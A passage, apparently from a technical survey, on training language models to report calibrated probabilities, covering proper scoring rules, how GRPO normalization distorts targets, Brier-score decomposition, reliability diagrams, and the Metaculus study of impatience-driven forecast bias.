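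*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* tests a similar reward on forecasts. Its training set contains about 52,000 open-ended questions that language models generated from news articles. Most of the answers are names of people or places. The paper compares three rewards for training the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, using 207 validation questions. The first reward was correctness alone. The second, which the paper calls the Brier score, is RLCR's full reward. It gives $1-(1-p)^2$ for a right answer at confidence $p$ and $-p^2$ for a wrong one. The third added another point to this for a right answer, so it counted correctness twice.

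Training on correctness alone produced a negative average score on the second measure, which is worse than giving every answer a confidence of 0%. RLCR's reward gave much better probabilities. The third reward matched it on the probability score and improved accuracy more. The model trained with RLCR's reward also answered "Unknown" with almost zero confidence in about 40% of samples, compared with about 4% under the third reward.

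The "Unknown" answers are a problem for the view that a proper reward is enough. Under this reward, naming the most likely answer is always the best policy, but its advantage over answering "Unknown" can be tiny. A guess with a 5% chance of being right, given with an honest confidence of 5%, earns an average of $0.05^2=0.0025$, while "Unknown" earns 0. An extra point for correctness raises the guess's average to 0.0525, 21 times as much. The same policy is best under both rewards, but training is far more likely to find it when the difference in reward is large.

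The type of training question also mattered. In a separate comparison with 20,000 training questions of each type, training on open-ended questions raised the model's score on open-ended questions from −0.009 to 0.086, while training on yes-or-no questions raised it only to 0.004. Training on yes-or-no questions did improve forecasts on other yes-or-no questions, which the researchers note agrees with earlier work by Turtel and others (2025).

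Ye and colleagues provide evidence that a proper reward can reduce the reporting gap itself. They gave the trained and untrained versions of their forecasting model the same sets of articles, so that neither could benefit from a better search. The trained version's Brier score was about 0.06 better on the 0-to-2 scale used for questions with several possible outcomes. It was also 0.035 better when neither version had any articles, so part of the advantage did not depend on reading the evidence better.

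### How GRPO can change the target

Even when a reward is proper, the updates computed from it may not be. The usual form of GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the spread of rewards in the group. Ye and colleagues prove that the subtraction is harmless because it multiplies the expected update by $1-1/G$ for a group of $G$ answers (15/16 for a group of 16) without changing its direction. The division can do harm because the spread depends on the outcome.

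For a yes-or-no question, let $q$ be the probability that the gathered evidence best supports. Let $\sigma_1$ be the standard deviation of the rewards across the model's reports if the event happens, and $\sigma_0$ the standard deviation if it doesn't. GRPO also adds a small constant $\epsilon$ to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. In a large group, updates after the event happens are therefore multiplied by $1/(\sigma_1+\epsilon)$, and updates after it fails to happen by $1/(\sigma_0+\epsilon)$. On average, this has the same effect as training on the original score with the two outcomes occurring in the proportions

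$$\frac{q}{\sigma_1+\epsilon} : \frac{1-q}{\sigma_0+\epsilon}.$$

A strictly proper score leads the model toward the probability that matches these proportions, which is

$$\tilde q = \frac{q/(\sigma_1+\epsilon)}{q/(\sigma_1+\epsilon)+(1-q)/(\sigma_0+\epsilon)}.$$

This is the two-outcome case of a result that Ye and colleagues prove for any number of outcomes. The new target $\tilde q$ equals $q$ only if the rewards have the same spread whichever outcome occurs.

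Under the Brier score, the spreads are usually different. Suppose the model's reports cluster closely around $m$. If the event happens, raising a report by a small amount $d$ increases its reward by about $2(1-m)d$. If it doesn't happen, the same change lowers the reward by about $2md$. The two spreads are therefore in the ratio $(1-m):m$, and if $\epsilon$ is small enough to ignore,

$$\tilde q = \frac{qm}{qm+(1-q)(1-m)}.$$

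If the evidence supports 70% and the reports already cluster around 70%, the target is $0.49/(0.49+0.09)$, or about 85%. The training therefore pushes a correct forecaster toward exaggeration. Once the reports reach 85%, the target rises to about 93%, and then to 97%. The target odds are always the true odds multiplied by the odds the model currently reports, so for an event more likely than not, the target stays above the reports until they reach 100%.

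Switching to another smooth, strictly proper score does not help, because the effects of a small change in the report have the same ratio, $(1-m):m$, for every such score. If the ratio were different, the honest report would not be the best one. The logarithmic score therefore has the same distorted target when reports are close together.

The distortion can also move reports toward 50% instead of exaggerating them. If the evidence supports 70% but the reports cluster around 40%, the target is about 61%. Ye and colleagues stress that their result describes a single update with the evidence held fixed. It does not predict where a whole training run will end, especially when the answers in a group come from different searches.

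Bereket and Leskovec had already reported in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) that the division can cause overconfidence about uncertain yes-or-no outcomes. Ye and colleagues then tested the effect on real forecasting questions. They trained GLM-4.5-Air with and without the division, using a Brier reward for one pair of models and a logarithmic reward for the other, and kept the rest of the set-up the same within each pair. They compared the models on 3,188 forecasts. With the Brier reward, the model's Brier score was 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it. With the logarithmic reward, the scores were 0.779 and 0.687.

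About half of the first difference came from invalid answers, each of which received the worst possible score. The model trained on the Brier reward with the division gave 121 invalid answers, compared with 3 for its counterpart. In the logarithmic pair, the counts were 10 and 13, so almost all of that pair's difference came from the forecasts themselves.

When Ye and colleagues compared only forecasts that were valid under both methods, both scores were still significantly better without the division, but accuracy did not differ significantly. The models trained with the division ranked the same outcomes first about as often but gave them probabilities that were too high, as the formula predicts for reports on the correct side of 50%. The confidence intervals cover variation across questions but not across repeated training runs.

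This result shows that a proper formula is not enough, but the trainer can easily fix the problem by omitting the division, as *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* did. A trainer who relies on a proper score therefore has to check the training code as well as the formula.

Ye and colleagues keep the logarithmic reward finite by treating any probability below 0.1% for the actual outcome as 0.1%, but they point out that the score is then no longer proper. A forecaster who believes an event has a 0.2% chance gets the best expected score by reporting 0%, because the penalty if the event happens is capped and the reward if it doesn't is slightly higher. The same holds for any belief below about 0.27%. Turtel and colleagues avoid this by limiting every report to between 0.1% and 99.9% before scoring, so a report of 0% scores no better than one of 0.1%.

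### Five proper scores, five results

Turtel and colleagues' main experiment shows how much the choice of score matters when every candidate is strictly proper and the updates omit the division. They trained GPT-OSS-120B five times, for 200 steps each, changing only the score between runs. They then tested each model on 965 questions not seen in training, taking five forecasts per question. About 28.5% of the events happened.

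The five scores differ in where they punish errors most. For a forecaster with belief $q$ who reports $p$, the expected reward under any smooth proper score changes with the report at the rate

$$(q-p)\,w(p),$$

where $w(p)$ is a weight that depends on the score. The rate is zero at $p=q$ and leads back toward $q$ from either side, which is why the honest report is best. But the size of $w(p)$ determines how strong the incentive is at each probability. It is constant for the Brier score and grows toward 0% and 100% for the logarithmic score. For the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by $\sqrt{p^2+(1-p)^2}$, it is moderately higher near 50%. The other two scores come from a family that lets the designer choose the weights. Beta(2,8) puts most weight on low probabilities, with a peak at 12.5%, and Beta(8,8) concentrates it around 50%.

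| Training reward | Calibration error | Brier score | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.043 | 0.165 | 454 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.045 | 0.168 | 790 |
| Spherical | 0.054 | 0.168 | 363 |
| Brier | 0.057 | 0.165 | 1,089 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.095 | 0.173 | 2,692 |
| None (untrained model) | 0.110 | 0.186 | 663 |

All five trained models had significantly better Brier scores than the untrained model, which supports the case for proper rewards. However, their calibration errors ranged from 0.043 to 0.095, and the model trained with Beta(8,8) was only slightly better calibrated than the untrained model, which had an error of 0.110.

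The weights may explain the poor result with Beta(8,8). This score penalizes a report of 20% when the evidence supports 10% about one fortieth as much as a report of 60% when the evidence supports 50%. The Brier score penalizes both errors equally. Most of the events in this data set did not happen, so many good forecasts were probably low, where Beta(8,8) gives the weakest incentive to be exact. Honest reporting is still the only way to get the best expected score under Beta(8,8), but a model can report probabilities far from the honest ones with almost no penalty.

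The smaller differences may be due to chance, since the main comparison used one training run per score. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the logarithmic and Brier runs three times each, the calibration errors overlapped, ranging from 0.031 to 0.063 for the logarithmic score and from 0.059 to 0.073 for the Brier score. The log-trained model now had the lower average Brier score, by a tiny margin. By a rough calculation, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show a calibration error of about 0.03 on 965 questions by chance. A more stable finding was that the Brier-trained models drew more information from the evidence, while the log-trained models had less bias and noise.

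The result for Beta(8,8) lies well outside the range of the repeated runs, but Turtel and colleagues did not repeat that run. The model trained with Beta(8,8) also wrote about seven times as many tokens, or pieces of text, as the one trained with the spherical score, so the five runs did not use equal computing power. The longest answers came with the largest error, so the extra computation did not improve calibration here. Turtel and colleagues also used the same learning rate and other settings for all five scores, and a score that did badly might have done better with settings tuned for it.

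### Noisy outcomes and conflicting updates

Even when a score gives a strong incentive, a single outcome is weak evidence of the right probability. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A report of 80% scores 0.01 worse on average than a report of 70%, but on a single question it scores 0.05 better if the event happens and 0.15 worse if it doesn't. The average difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 340 such questions. For a report of 75%, it takes about 1,340. Turtel and colleagues had 7,076 training questions, which covered the whole range of probabilities, so training could easily leave a small exaggeration at one level uncorrected.

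In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) go further and report that training on outcomes worsens calibration in practice. They trained models to state a team's chance of winning during an American football game, with the betting market as a reference. They attribute the worse calibration to noise in single outcomes and to how the updates change the model's written reasoning. If a 70% favorite loses, the update makes the model less likely to repeat both a good forecast and the reasoning behind it.

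To fix this, they replace the outcome with the share of past games that teams won from a similar position. They also prevent the updates from changing the reasoning, either by having the model state a probability directly or by leaving the reasoning out of the update. With direct answers, a model with seven billion parameters became as well calibrated as the betting market. It was better calibrated than a leading general model without special training, though the two had the same Brier score.

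Using the past win rate removes much of the noise, but it also changes the model's incentive. Suppose teams in this position have won 70% of the time, but the forecaster knows that the quarterback has just been injured and believes the chance is 50%. If she is rewarded for being close to the past rate, her reward is highest when she reports 70%. The replacement works well only when the forecaster knows little that the past rate leaves out. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, the model and a simple table of past results had the same Brier score, and the researchers attribute the market's small advantage over both to live information that neither had.

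Training on single outcomes does not always damage calibration. Turtel and colleagues also used one outcome per question and allowed the updates to change the reasoning, and all five of their models became better calibrated. The difference might come from the questions, the models or the training methods.

Another objection concerns rewards that combine correctness with a probability score. Ma and colleagues (2026), who propose a training method called DCPO, claim that the gradients for accuracy and calibration conflict, so an update that improves one can worsen the other. This can happen in RLCR. Suppose a model can give one answer with a 40% chance of being right or another with a 10% chance, and reports the true chance as its confidence in either case. On average, the first answer earns 0.30 more for correctness, but the second earns 0.15 more from the Brier term because its likely failure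 is easier to predict. The first answer still earns more in total, but by only 0.15.

This conflict arises on hard questions, where even the best answer is probably wrong. If both answers have at least a 50% chance of being right, both terms favor the better one. Since the sum always ranks the answers correctly, the conflict weakens the incentive to give the better answer but doesn't reverse it. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, RLCR was slightly less accurate than training on correctness alone, by 0.9 percentage points on HotpotQA and 0.2 on mathematics. A variant with an extra round of fine-tuning before RLCR scored 43.8% on unfamiliar questions, compared with 52.5% for the model trained on correctness alone, but Damani and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning made the model forget what it knew.

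### What remains after finite training

A proper score limits how far the reports can be from the evidence, provided that the trainer knows how close the model has come to the best possible reward. Under the Brier score, the reporting gap is an average squared distance. If a model is within 0.01 of the best score for its evidence, its typical error (the square root of that average) is at most 10 percentage points. To lower that limit to 5 points, the model has to come within 0.0025. The average scores of Turtel and colleagues' three Brier-trained models ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, so repeated runs with the same reward differed by up to 0.0047, almost twice that margin.

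In practice, the trainer doesn't know the best possible score, so a Brier score of 0.165 could come from a model that reports exactly what its evidence supports on difficult questions, or from one that exaggerates on easier ones. A limit on the average also allows large errors on a rare type of question, and it doesn't cover types that the test left out, as the rise in RLCR's calibration error from 0.03 to 0.21 shows.

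How a distortion changes during training can indicate its source. If a model misreports only because it has trained too little on a proper score, further training on new questions should on average bring its reports closer to what the evidence supports. If the reward or the update favors a false report, further training should worsen the distortion until it reaches the level that the reward or update most favors. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, the models trained with GRPO's division fell further behind the others as training went on, under both the Brier and the logarithmic rewards. A trainer who saves copies of the model during training can look for the same pattern, but needs questions with known outcomes to measure it.

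## The case for judging reports by outcomes

When outcomes are known, evaluators can also check reports against them without a theory of training. Supporters of this test argue that if a forecaster's reports are distorted in a consistent direction, the comparison will reveal it, whatever she believes and however her reward works. The test can identify bad reports but not the motive behind them.

### Splitting the Brier score

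A bad Brier score can come from misstated probabilities or from a lack of evidence. Allan Murphy, in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), split the score into three terms that help to separate the two. Put all forecasts with the same report into one group. Let $n_k$ be the number of forecasts in group $k$, $p_k$ their report, and $f_k$ the share of their events that happened. Let $N$ be the number of forecasts in total and $f$ the share of all events that happened. Then the average Brier score is

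$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(p_k-f_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(f_k-f)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{f(1-f)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

Reliability is a penalty for miscalibration, and it is zero when calibration is perfect. Resolution improves the score, and it is higher when the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is the score of someone who always reports the overall rate, so it depends only on the questions.

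In this example, a forecaster answers 1,000 questions. She believes the probability is 30% on half of them and 70% on the other half. Her beliefs are calibrated, so half of the events happen and uncertainty is 0.25. If she reports honestly, reliability is zero and resolution is $0.2^2=0.04$, which gives a Brier score of 0.210. The table compares honest reporting with three alternatives. The last two columns are measures of calibration explained below.

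| Reports | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Calibration error | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 30% and 70% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.2100 | 0 | 1 |
| Extremized: 22% and 78% | 0.0064 | 0.04 | 0.2164 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Hedged: 34% and 66% | 0.0016 | 0.04 | 0.2116 | 0.04 | 1.25 |
| Honest but less informed: 40% and 60% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.2400 | 0 | 1 |

The less informed forecaster has read too little to sort the questions properly. Three quarters of the questions in her 40% group have a 30% chance and one quarter have a 70% chance, so 40% is the right report for the group. Her reports are calibrated, but she scores much worse than the extremizer. In this example, misreporting changes only reliability, while lost information changes only resolution.

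Suppose she stretches her 40% and 60% to 30% and 70% to look better informed. Nobody could tell her list of reports from the honest, well-informed forecaster's. But scored against the outcomes, her reports would have a reliability of 0.01, a resolution of 0.01 and a Brier score of 0.25, no better than reporting 50% every time.

Comparing a forecaster's sharpness with her resolution is a quick check. Sharpness is the average squared distance of the reports from the overall event rate, and it equals resolution when the forecaster is calibrated. The extremizer's sharpness is 0.0784 and her resolution is 0.04, so her reports vary more than the events justify. The hedger's reports vary too little, with a sharpness of 0.0256. Some statisticians use the word differently. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) applies it to the variation in outcomes that remains once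 the report is known.

*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that every proper score has the same two parts, reliability and resolution, and that a better-informed forecaster has better resolution.

However, misreporting can also damage resolution if it gives different beliefs the same report. The early bonus, for example, turned every belief between 70% and 90% into a report of 90%. Suppose half of these reports come from beliefs of 72% and half from beliefs of 88%, and that the beliefs are calibrated. The events then happen 80% of the time, so the reliability penalty is $0.1^2=0.01$, but the average squared difference between belief and report is 0.0164. The remaining 0.0064 is lost resolution, because the reports no longer separate the 72% events from the 88% events.

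In general, if $q^H$ is the best forecast from the evidence the forecaster gathered, then under the Brier score

$$\text{reporting gap} = \text{reliability} + \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(q^H \mid p)\big].$$

The last term is the variation in the best forecast among questions with the same report. It can't be negative, so, with enough data, the reliability term gives a minimum for the reporting gap. A large reliability term proves that the reports reflect the evidence poorly, but they can still reflect it poorly when the term is zero.

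The distinction also matters to a client who wants to repair the forecasts. The weather researchers Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical correction can fix reliability but not resolution. A client who learns that events reported at 78% happen 70% of the time can read every 78% as 70%. But if the forecaster has merged 72% and 88% into one report, no correction of that number can separate them. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that the split, applied to a limited sample, gives too optimistic an estimate of the score after correction, so a client should expect less from a correction than past data suggest.

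### Calibration curves and bins

A reliability diagram plots the share of events that happened against the reported probability. Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. An extremizer's points fall below it for high reports and above it for low ones, and a hedger's do the opposite. If a forecaster inflates every report, all the points fall below the diagonal.

The calibration slope, which is the slope of the straight line that best predicts outcomes from reports, summarizes the tilt in one number. In the example, the event rates are 40 points apart. The extremizer's reports are 56 points apart, so its slope is $40/56\approx 0.71$. The hedger's reports are 32 points apart, so its slope is $40/32=1.25$. An auditor who suspects a linear bonus of weight $\lambda$ can compare the slope with $1/(1+\lambda)$, the slope the bonus would produce if beliefs were calibrated and no report had reached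 0% or 100%.

Random variation in the reports can look like extremizing. Suppose the forecaster has calibrated beliefs of 30% and 70%, but her reports are randomly ten points too high or too low. Events happen 70% of the time whether she says 60% or 80%. The slope of outcomes on reports is 0.8, although she doesn't exaggerate on average. With a language model, an auditor can measure this variation by asking the same question several times.

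Most forecasters report many different probabilities, so an auditor usually has to group nearby reports into bins, and the choice of bins can matter a lot. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) presents reliability diagrams for 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, in which the curves for 9, 10 and 11 bins differ drastically. With ten bins, each bin holds fewer than nine forecasts on average, and the event rate among nine forecasts can easily be 15 percentage points off by chance.

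The calibration errors quoted so far are expected calibration errors, which have the same problem. Turtel and colleagues compute this measure by sorting reports into ten bins, taking the distance between the average report and the event rate in each, and averaging these distances, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. Opposite errors within a bin cancel. If a linear bonus with $\lambda=0.4$ turns beliefs of 45% and 55% into reports of 43% and 57%, a bin from 40% to 60% shows no error, because the average report and the event rate are both 50%. Splitting that bin at 50% gives an error of two points. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) notes that the choice of bins matters less in larger datasets.

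More bins also produce more false miscalibration. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, gives a correction, due to Ferro and Fricker, that subtracts approximately

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_k f_k(1-f_k)$$

from the reliability term. With 1,000 forecasts spread evenly over ten bins, this comes to about 0.0017 for a calibrated forecaster. That is slightly more than the hedger's entire penalty in the table. An auditor who omitted the correction could mistake an honest forecaster for a hedger of that size.

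The correction removes most of the average error but not the variation between samples. Siegert simulated forecasts that matched the true probability, except that they were 100% when it was 55%. This raised the true reliability term to 0.034, enough to make the forecasts worse than always reporting the overall rate of 30%. Over 100 simulated sets of 250 forecasts, the uncorrected estimate was too high by 0.003 on average and the corrected one too low by 0.001. Estimates from single sets typically varied by 0.012 either way, far more than the correction changed them.

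Dimitriadis and colleagues avoid arbitrary bins by assuming that higher reports never go with lower event rates. Their procedure starts with one group for each report and merges neighbors that break this rule. If 5 of 10 events reported at 60% happened but only 4 of 10 reported at 65%, the procedure joins the two groups and assigns both an event rate of 9 in 20, or 45%. It repeats this until the rates never fall as the reports rise. Everyone who applies the method to the same data gets the same curve.

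The assumption can fail under some combined scores. Good Judgment Open's old rule could lead a forecaster who believed 10% to report 74%. If the forecaster also answers ordinary questions honestly, the event rate might drop for reports near 74% and rise again for higher ones, and the procedure would average away part of this drop. An auditor who suspects such a rule should also look at the unmerged groups.

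Dimitriadis and colleagues also add a band around the diagonal that shows how far a calibrated forecaster's curve could stray by chance. They compute the band by repeatedly simulating outcomes as if every report were correct. To summarize miscalibration in a single number, *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) recommends the square root of the miscalibration term, which is in units of probability. The extremizer's miscalibration term of 0.0064 becomes 0.08, or 8 percentage points.

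Reliability diagrams usually include a histogram of the reports. Even before any question resolves, it would show the bunching at 90% that the early bonus produces. But a forecaster who prefers round numbers would also produce spikes, and a set of easy questions could produce many high reports. Outcomes help to separate these cases. If the bonus caused the spike, events reported at 90% should happen less than 90% of the time. Rounding to the nearest 10% would combine beliefs from both sides of 90%, so the event rate should stay close to 90%.

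### Bias, information and noise

In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) divide forecasting performance differently, into the three parts listed in the title. They developed their model on data from forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, to find out why measures such as training in probabilistic reasoning improved accuracy. Bias is a consistent tendency to report probabilities that are too high or too low. Information is the variation in reports that correlates with the outcomes, and noise is the remaining variation. The model estimates all three from reports and outcomes, assuming that normally distributed variables underlie both.

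Turtel and colleagues used it to compare their five trained models with the untrained one. The table shows how much each component improved the estimated Brier score, as a percentage of the untrained model's score.

| Training reward | Less bias | More information | Less noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 10.0 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 | 9.9 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 | 5.8 |

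The model trained with Beta(8,8) had by far the worst calibration of the five. It gained as much information as the Brier-trained model but turned that information into probabilities poorly. A trainer who saw only the overall score might have tried to improve the model with better evidence. The totals are estimates from the model and differ from the observed improvements by one to two percentage points.

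The method suits some distortions better than others. An impatient forecaster who inflates the probability of every event that could happen early will show bias. A forecaster who turns 30% into 22% and 70% into 78% shows no bias in this sense, because she leans toward neither "yes" nor "no", and her exaggeration has to appear in the model's other components. The calibration slope is easier to interpret for symmetrical extremizing or hedging.

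### How many outcomes a test needs

Among $n$ independent events with a 70% chance, the share that happens has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.21/n}$. A test at the usual 5% level reports a discrepancy if the gap between report and event rate exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To do so in 80% of cases, the true gap $d$ has to be about 2.8 standard errors, so

$$n \approx \frac{2.8^2 \times 0.21}{d^2}.$$

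Detecting that a forecaster reports 78% for events that happen 70% of the time takes about 260 resolved questions. If the forecaster reports 66% for those events, detection takes about 1,030 questions, because a distortion half as large requires four times the data. Detecting a two-point distortion would take more than 4,000.

In the example with 1,000 questions, the auditor can use both halves by restating each "22% yes" as "78% no". All 1,000 questions together are plenty to catch the extremizer, but they give only about an 80% chance of catching the hedger. If the reports had been spread over the whole range, a test of any single probability would have had far fewer questions.

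Comparing reports with event rates still takes fewer questions than comparing scores. By the same standard, the exaggeration from 70% to 80% is detectable in the event rate after about 84 questions, compared with about 340 for Brier scores.

Asking the same question again doesn't add another outcome. With five forecasts per question, Turtel and colleagues had 4,825 forecasts but only 965 outcomes. Related questions also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Twenty questions about one war may all depend on whether the fighting stops, but the formula above treats their outcomes as independent.

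### The Metaculus test

Hoga and Lehmann compare the same people's calibration on questions where the reward encourages a distortion and questions where it doesn't, because a forecaster's overall calibration can't show whether the reward caused her errors. Their data come from Metaculus, a forecasting platform that awards reputational tokens according to the logarithmic score soon after the outcome is known. Impatient forecasters therefore have a reason to overstate the probability of events that can happen early, but not of events whose outcome becomes known on a fixed date.

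Hoga and Lehmann collected all 2,005 yes-or-no questions for which Metaculus had data in August 2024 and classified them by hand. They found 775 fixed-date questions, whose outcome could become known only at a scheduled time, such as whether the Olympic men's 100-meter final would break a record. Another 798 were open-date questions, which could resolve early as yes but not as no, such as whether Ukraine would cut the land bridge to Crimea before 2024. Of the rest, 197 could resolve early only as no, and 235 were ambiguous.

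Hoga and Lehmann included only questions whose deadlines had passed when they collected the data, which meant dropping 35. Otherwise, the sample would have included events that had already happened but left out questions that were still open. For example, if 100 questions ask whether an event will happen within two years, each with a 30% chance of a "yes", and 15 events happen in the first year, a sample of the questions resolved by then would have an event rate of 100%. Honest forecasts of 30% would look far too low. Sorting forecasts by how long the event took would create the same bias, so they don't estimate how the distortion grows with the wait.

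The main comparison covers the 202 forecasters who made at least 80 predictions on each type of question, covering at least 40 different events of each type. Together they made 215,581 forecasts. Comparing each forecaster with herself rules out the explanation that careless people prefer open-date questions.

The topics also differed, with elections making up a quarter of the forecasts on fixed-date questions and 3% of those on open-date questions. Hoga and Lehmann therefore used 80 topic labels to estimate the probability that a question would be open-date, and weighted each forecast by the inverse of the estimated probability of its question's type. If a tenth of the questions on a topic are open-date, each forecast on those questions counts ten times, and each forecast on the fixed-date ones counts about 1.1 times. This weighting gives the two types a similar mix of topics.

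For each forecaster, they fitted a straight calibration line to each type of question:

$$f = \beta_0 + \beta_1 p + \beta_2 v + \beta_3 v p,$$

where $p$ is the report, $f$ is the share of events that happened at that report, and $v$ is 1 for open-date questions and 0 for fixed-date ones. If the type of question made no difference, $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$ would both be zero. The average estimate of $\beta_3$, the change in slope, was −0.129 with a standard error of 0.012. The change in the starting level, $\beta_2$, was 0.0095 and not statistically significant. For fixed-date questions, the line started at −0.051 and had a slope of 1.067.

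Solving the equation for $p$ gives the average report for events that happened at a given rate.

| Share of events that happened | Report on fixed-date questions | Report on open-date questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.1% | 15.1% |
| 30% | 32.9% | 36.4% |
| 50% | 51.6% | 57.7% |
| 70% | 70.4% | 79.1% |
| 90% | 89.1% | 100.4% |

A straight line fits poorly at the top of the range, where it gives an impossible 100.4%. Hoga and Lehmann interpret the slope above 1 on fixed-date questions as a slight pull toward 50%, which they say risk aversion could partly explain. They estimate that miscalibration added 0.0023 to the Brier score on fixed-date questions and about 0.011 on open-date ones. The square roots of these amounts are about 5 and 10 percentage points.

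The result hardly depends on the adjustments. Without topic weighting, the change in slope was −0.131, and in a simple pooled comparison it was −0.095. Forecasters often update their predictions, so Hoga and Lehmann repeated the analysis with only each person's first forecast on a question, then with only the last. They expected a larger effect for first forecasts, which are made longer before the question resolves. The change was −0.124 for first forecasts and −0.115 for last forecasts, in the expected order but too close to show a real difference.

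Hoga and Lehmann also examined the 197 questions on which the reward favors a report that is too low. One asked whether Germany would win the 2018 World Cup, which a defeat could rule out early but only the final could confirm. On average, reports on these questions were lower than reports on fixed-date questions with the same event rate. The pattern was less clear-cut, and most of these questions concerned sports competitions, so they could not run the full analysis. Still, the reversal is evidence against a general tendency to say "yes" too often. They argue that a cognitive bias would be unlikely to change direction with the wording of a question. However, a tendency to expect matters to be settled sooner than they are would do so, because it would raise forecasts of early events and lower forecasts for teams that can be knocked out early.

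The statistical evidence is probably weaker than the small standard error suggests. The analysis treats the 202 forecasters as separate sources of evidence, but they answered many of the same questions. If unusually few open-date events happened in these years, their forecasts would all look too high. Overall, the average forecast exceeded the event rate by about 7 points on fixed-date questions and 11 on open-date ones. With about 1,570 events, this 4-point difference has a standard error of roughly 2 points, so it is only about twice what chance would typically produce.

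Impatience also can't explain the highest reports. Under the weighted formula, it multiplies the odds by at most the value of early tokens relative to late ones. In Hoga and Lehmann's calibration curve, open-date events never happened more than 90% of the time, even when forecasters reported 99%. To turn odds of 9 to 1 into odds of 99 to 1, a forecaster would have to value early tokens at 11 times late ones, even though the median forecast looked only 118 days ahead. Some other error, perhaps overconfidence about events that seem imminent, must have inflated these reports. The results are good evidence that open-date forecasts on Metaculus were too high, and moderate evidence that the timing of rewards was one of the reasons.

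### Sorting questions for a trained model

An auditor can apply the same design to a language model by sorting test questions by how the training reward scores them. Suppose the trainer gave the bonus for reports of 90% or more only on questions marked urgent. The auditor collects the model's 90% reports on new questions of both kinds. If the model follows the incentive and its beliefs are calibrated, the events it reports at 90% should happen about 80% of the time on urgent questions and about 90% of the time on the others. Detecting this difference with the same power as before takes about 200 reports in each group. Smaller differences require far more reports. Detecting an eight-point gap between two groups of events near 70% takes about 515 questions in each group, twice as many per group as comparing one group with its stated probability.

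Trained models allow a cleaner test than Metaculus did. They answer every question they receive, so self-selection is not a problem. The trainer can also mark questions as urgent at random, which balances the topics without weights. If the marks have to follow real urgency, the auditor can run the untrained model on the same questions and subtract any difference it already shows between urgent and other questions, such as greater overconfidence about the urgent ones. An effect of the bonus would appear only after training.

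The comparison works only if the model can recognize which questions carry the bonus. If the urgent mark was visible to the reward code but not to the model, training may raise the model's reports on every question. Both groups would then be equally miscalibrated, and the auditor would find that the model generally exaggerates but would find no difference between the groups to link to the bonus.

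### Delay, selection and cancellation

Outcome tests are slow, especially for long-term questions, where distortion may be worst. Hoga and Lehmann expect impatience to affect long-term forecasts more, but they could not include most of Metaculus's long-term questions in their data because those questions had not resolved. A company that retrains its model every few months may replace it before a thousand new questions have resolved.

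Questions that have already been resolved provide outcomes at once, but the model may have learned the answers in training or may find them in a search. Turtel and colleagues limited this risk by giving their models only news from before each question's cutoff date. Testing a model this way can quickly check how it reports on evidence that others have selected, but not how it behaves when it chooses its own evidence and decides when to stop.

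Selection can also come from the forecaster. A person who answers only questions she finds easy may be perfectly calibrated on them, but her record is weak evidence of her calibration on the rest. The auditor can require an answer to every question, but still has to choose the questions. A set made from news reports covers the kinds of event that newspapers write about. If the reward encourages exaggeration only on obscure technical questions, the auditor won't detect it with that set, however many outcomes it contains.

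Opposite distortions are harder to deal with, because they can cancel even in a large and representative sample. Suppose a model reports 75% on two kinds of question. It has raised a calibrated belief of 70% on events that can happen early, and lowered a calibrated belief of 80% on events that can only be ruled out early. With equal numbers of each, 75% of the events happen. The reliability term is zero and the point on the reliability diagram lies on the diagonal, although every report is five points away from the belief behind it. The whole reporting gap of 0.0025 appears as lower resolution, which looks like missing information.

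Sorting the questions by type would reveal both errors. An auditor who knows the reward formula can choose the right groups in advance. An auditor without the formula can try many ways of dividing the questions, but about one in twenty irrelevant divisions will appear to show a distortion when tested at the 5% level. Any distortion found this way therefore needs to be confirmed on questions that have not yet resolved.

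## The case for judging reports by their consistency

Supporters of consistency checks compare a forecaster's reports with one another, because they hold that honest reports of a single set of beliefs must obey the rules of probability. An auditor can find a contradiction on the day of the forecast, without waiting for outcomes that may be decades away.

The checks rest on a theorem by Bruno de Finetti about Dutch books, which are sets of bets that make money for the bettor whatever happens. As Andrews explains in *Revealed Rationality* (2026), a set of reported probabilities fits some probability distribution if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book by betting at the odds they imply. A set of reports that passes this test will also pass any other consistency check on the same reports.

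The argument depends on the forecaster's beliefs being consistent. An honest forecaster with inconsistent beliefs will also give reports that contradict each other, so an auditor who finds a contradiction still has to work out its cause.

### How the checks work

The simplest check is whether the reported probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 100%. The same rule applies to any full set of mutually exclusive outcomes, for example that a bill passes by the end of June, later in the year, or not this year.

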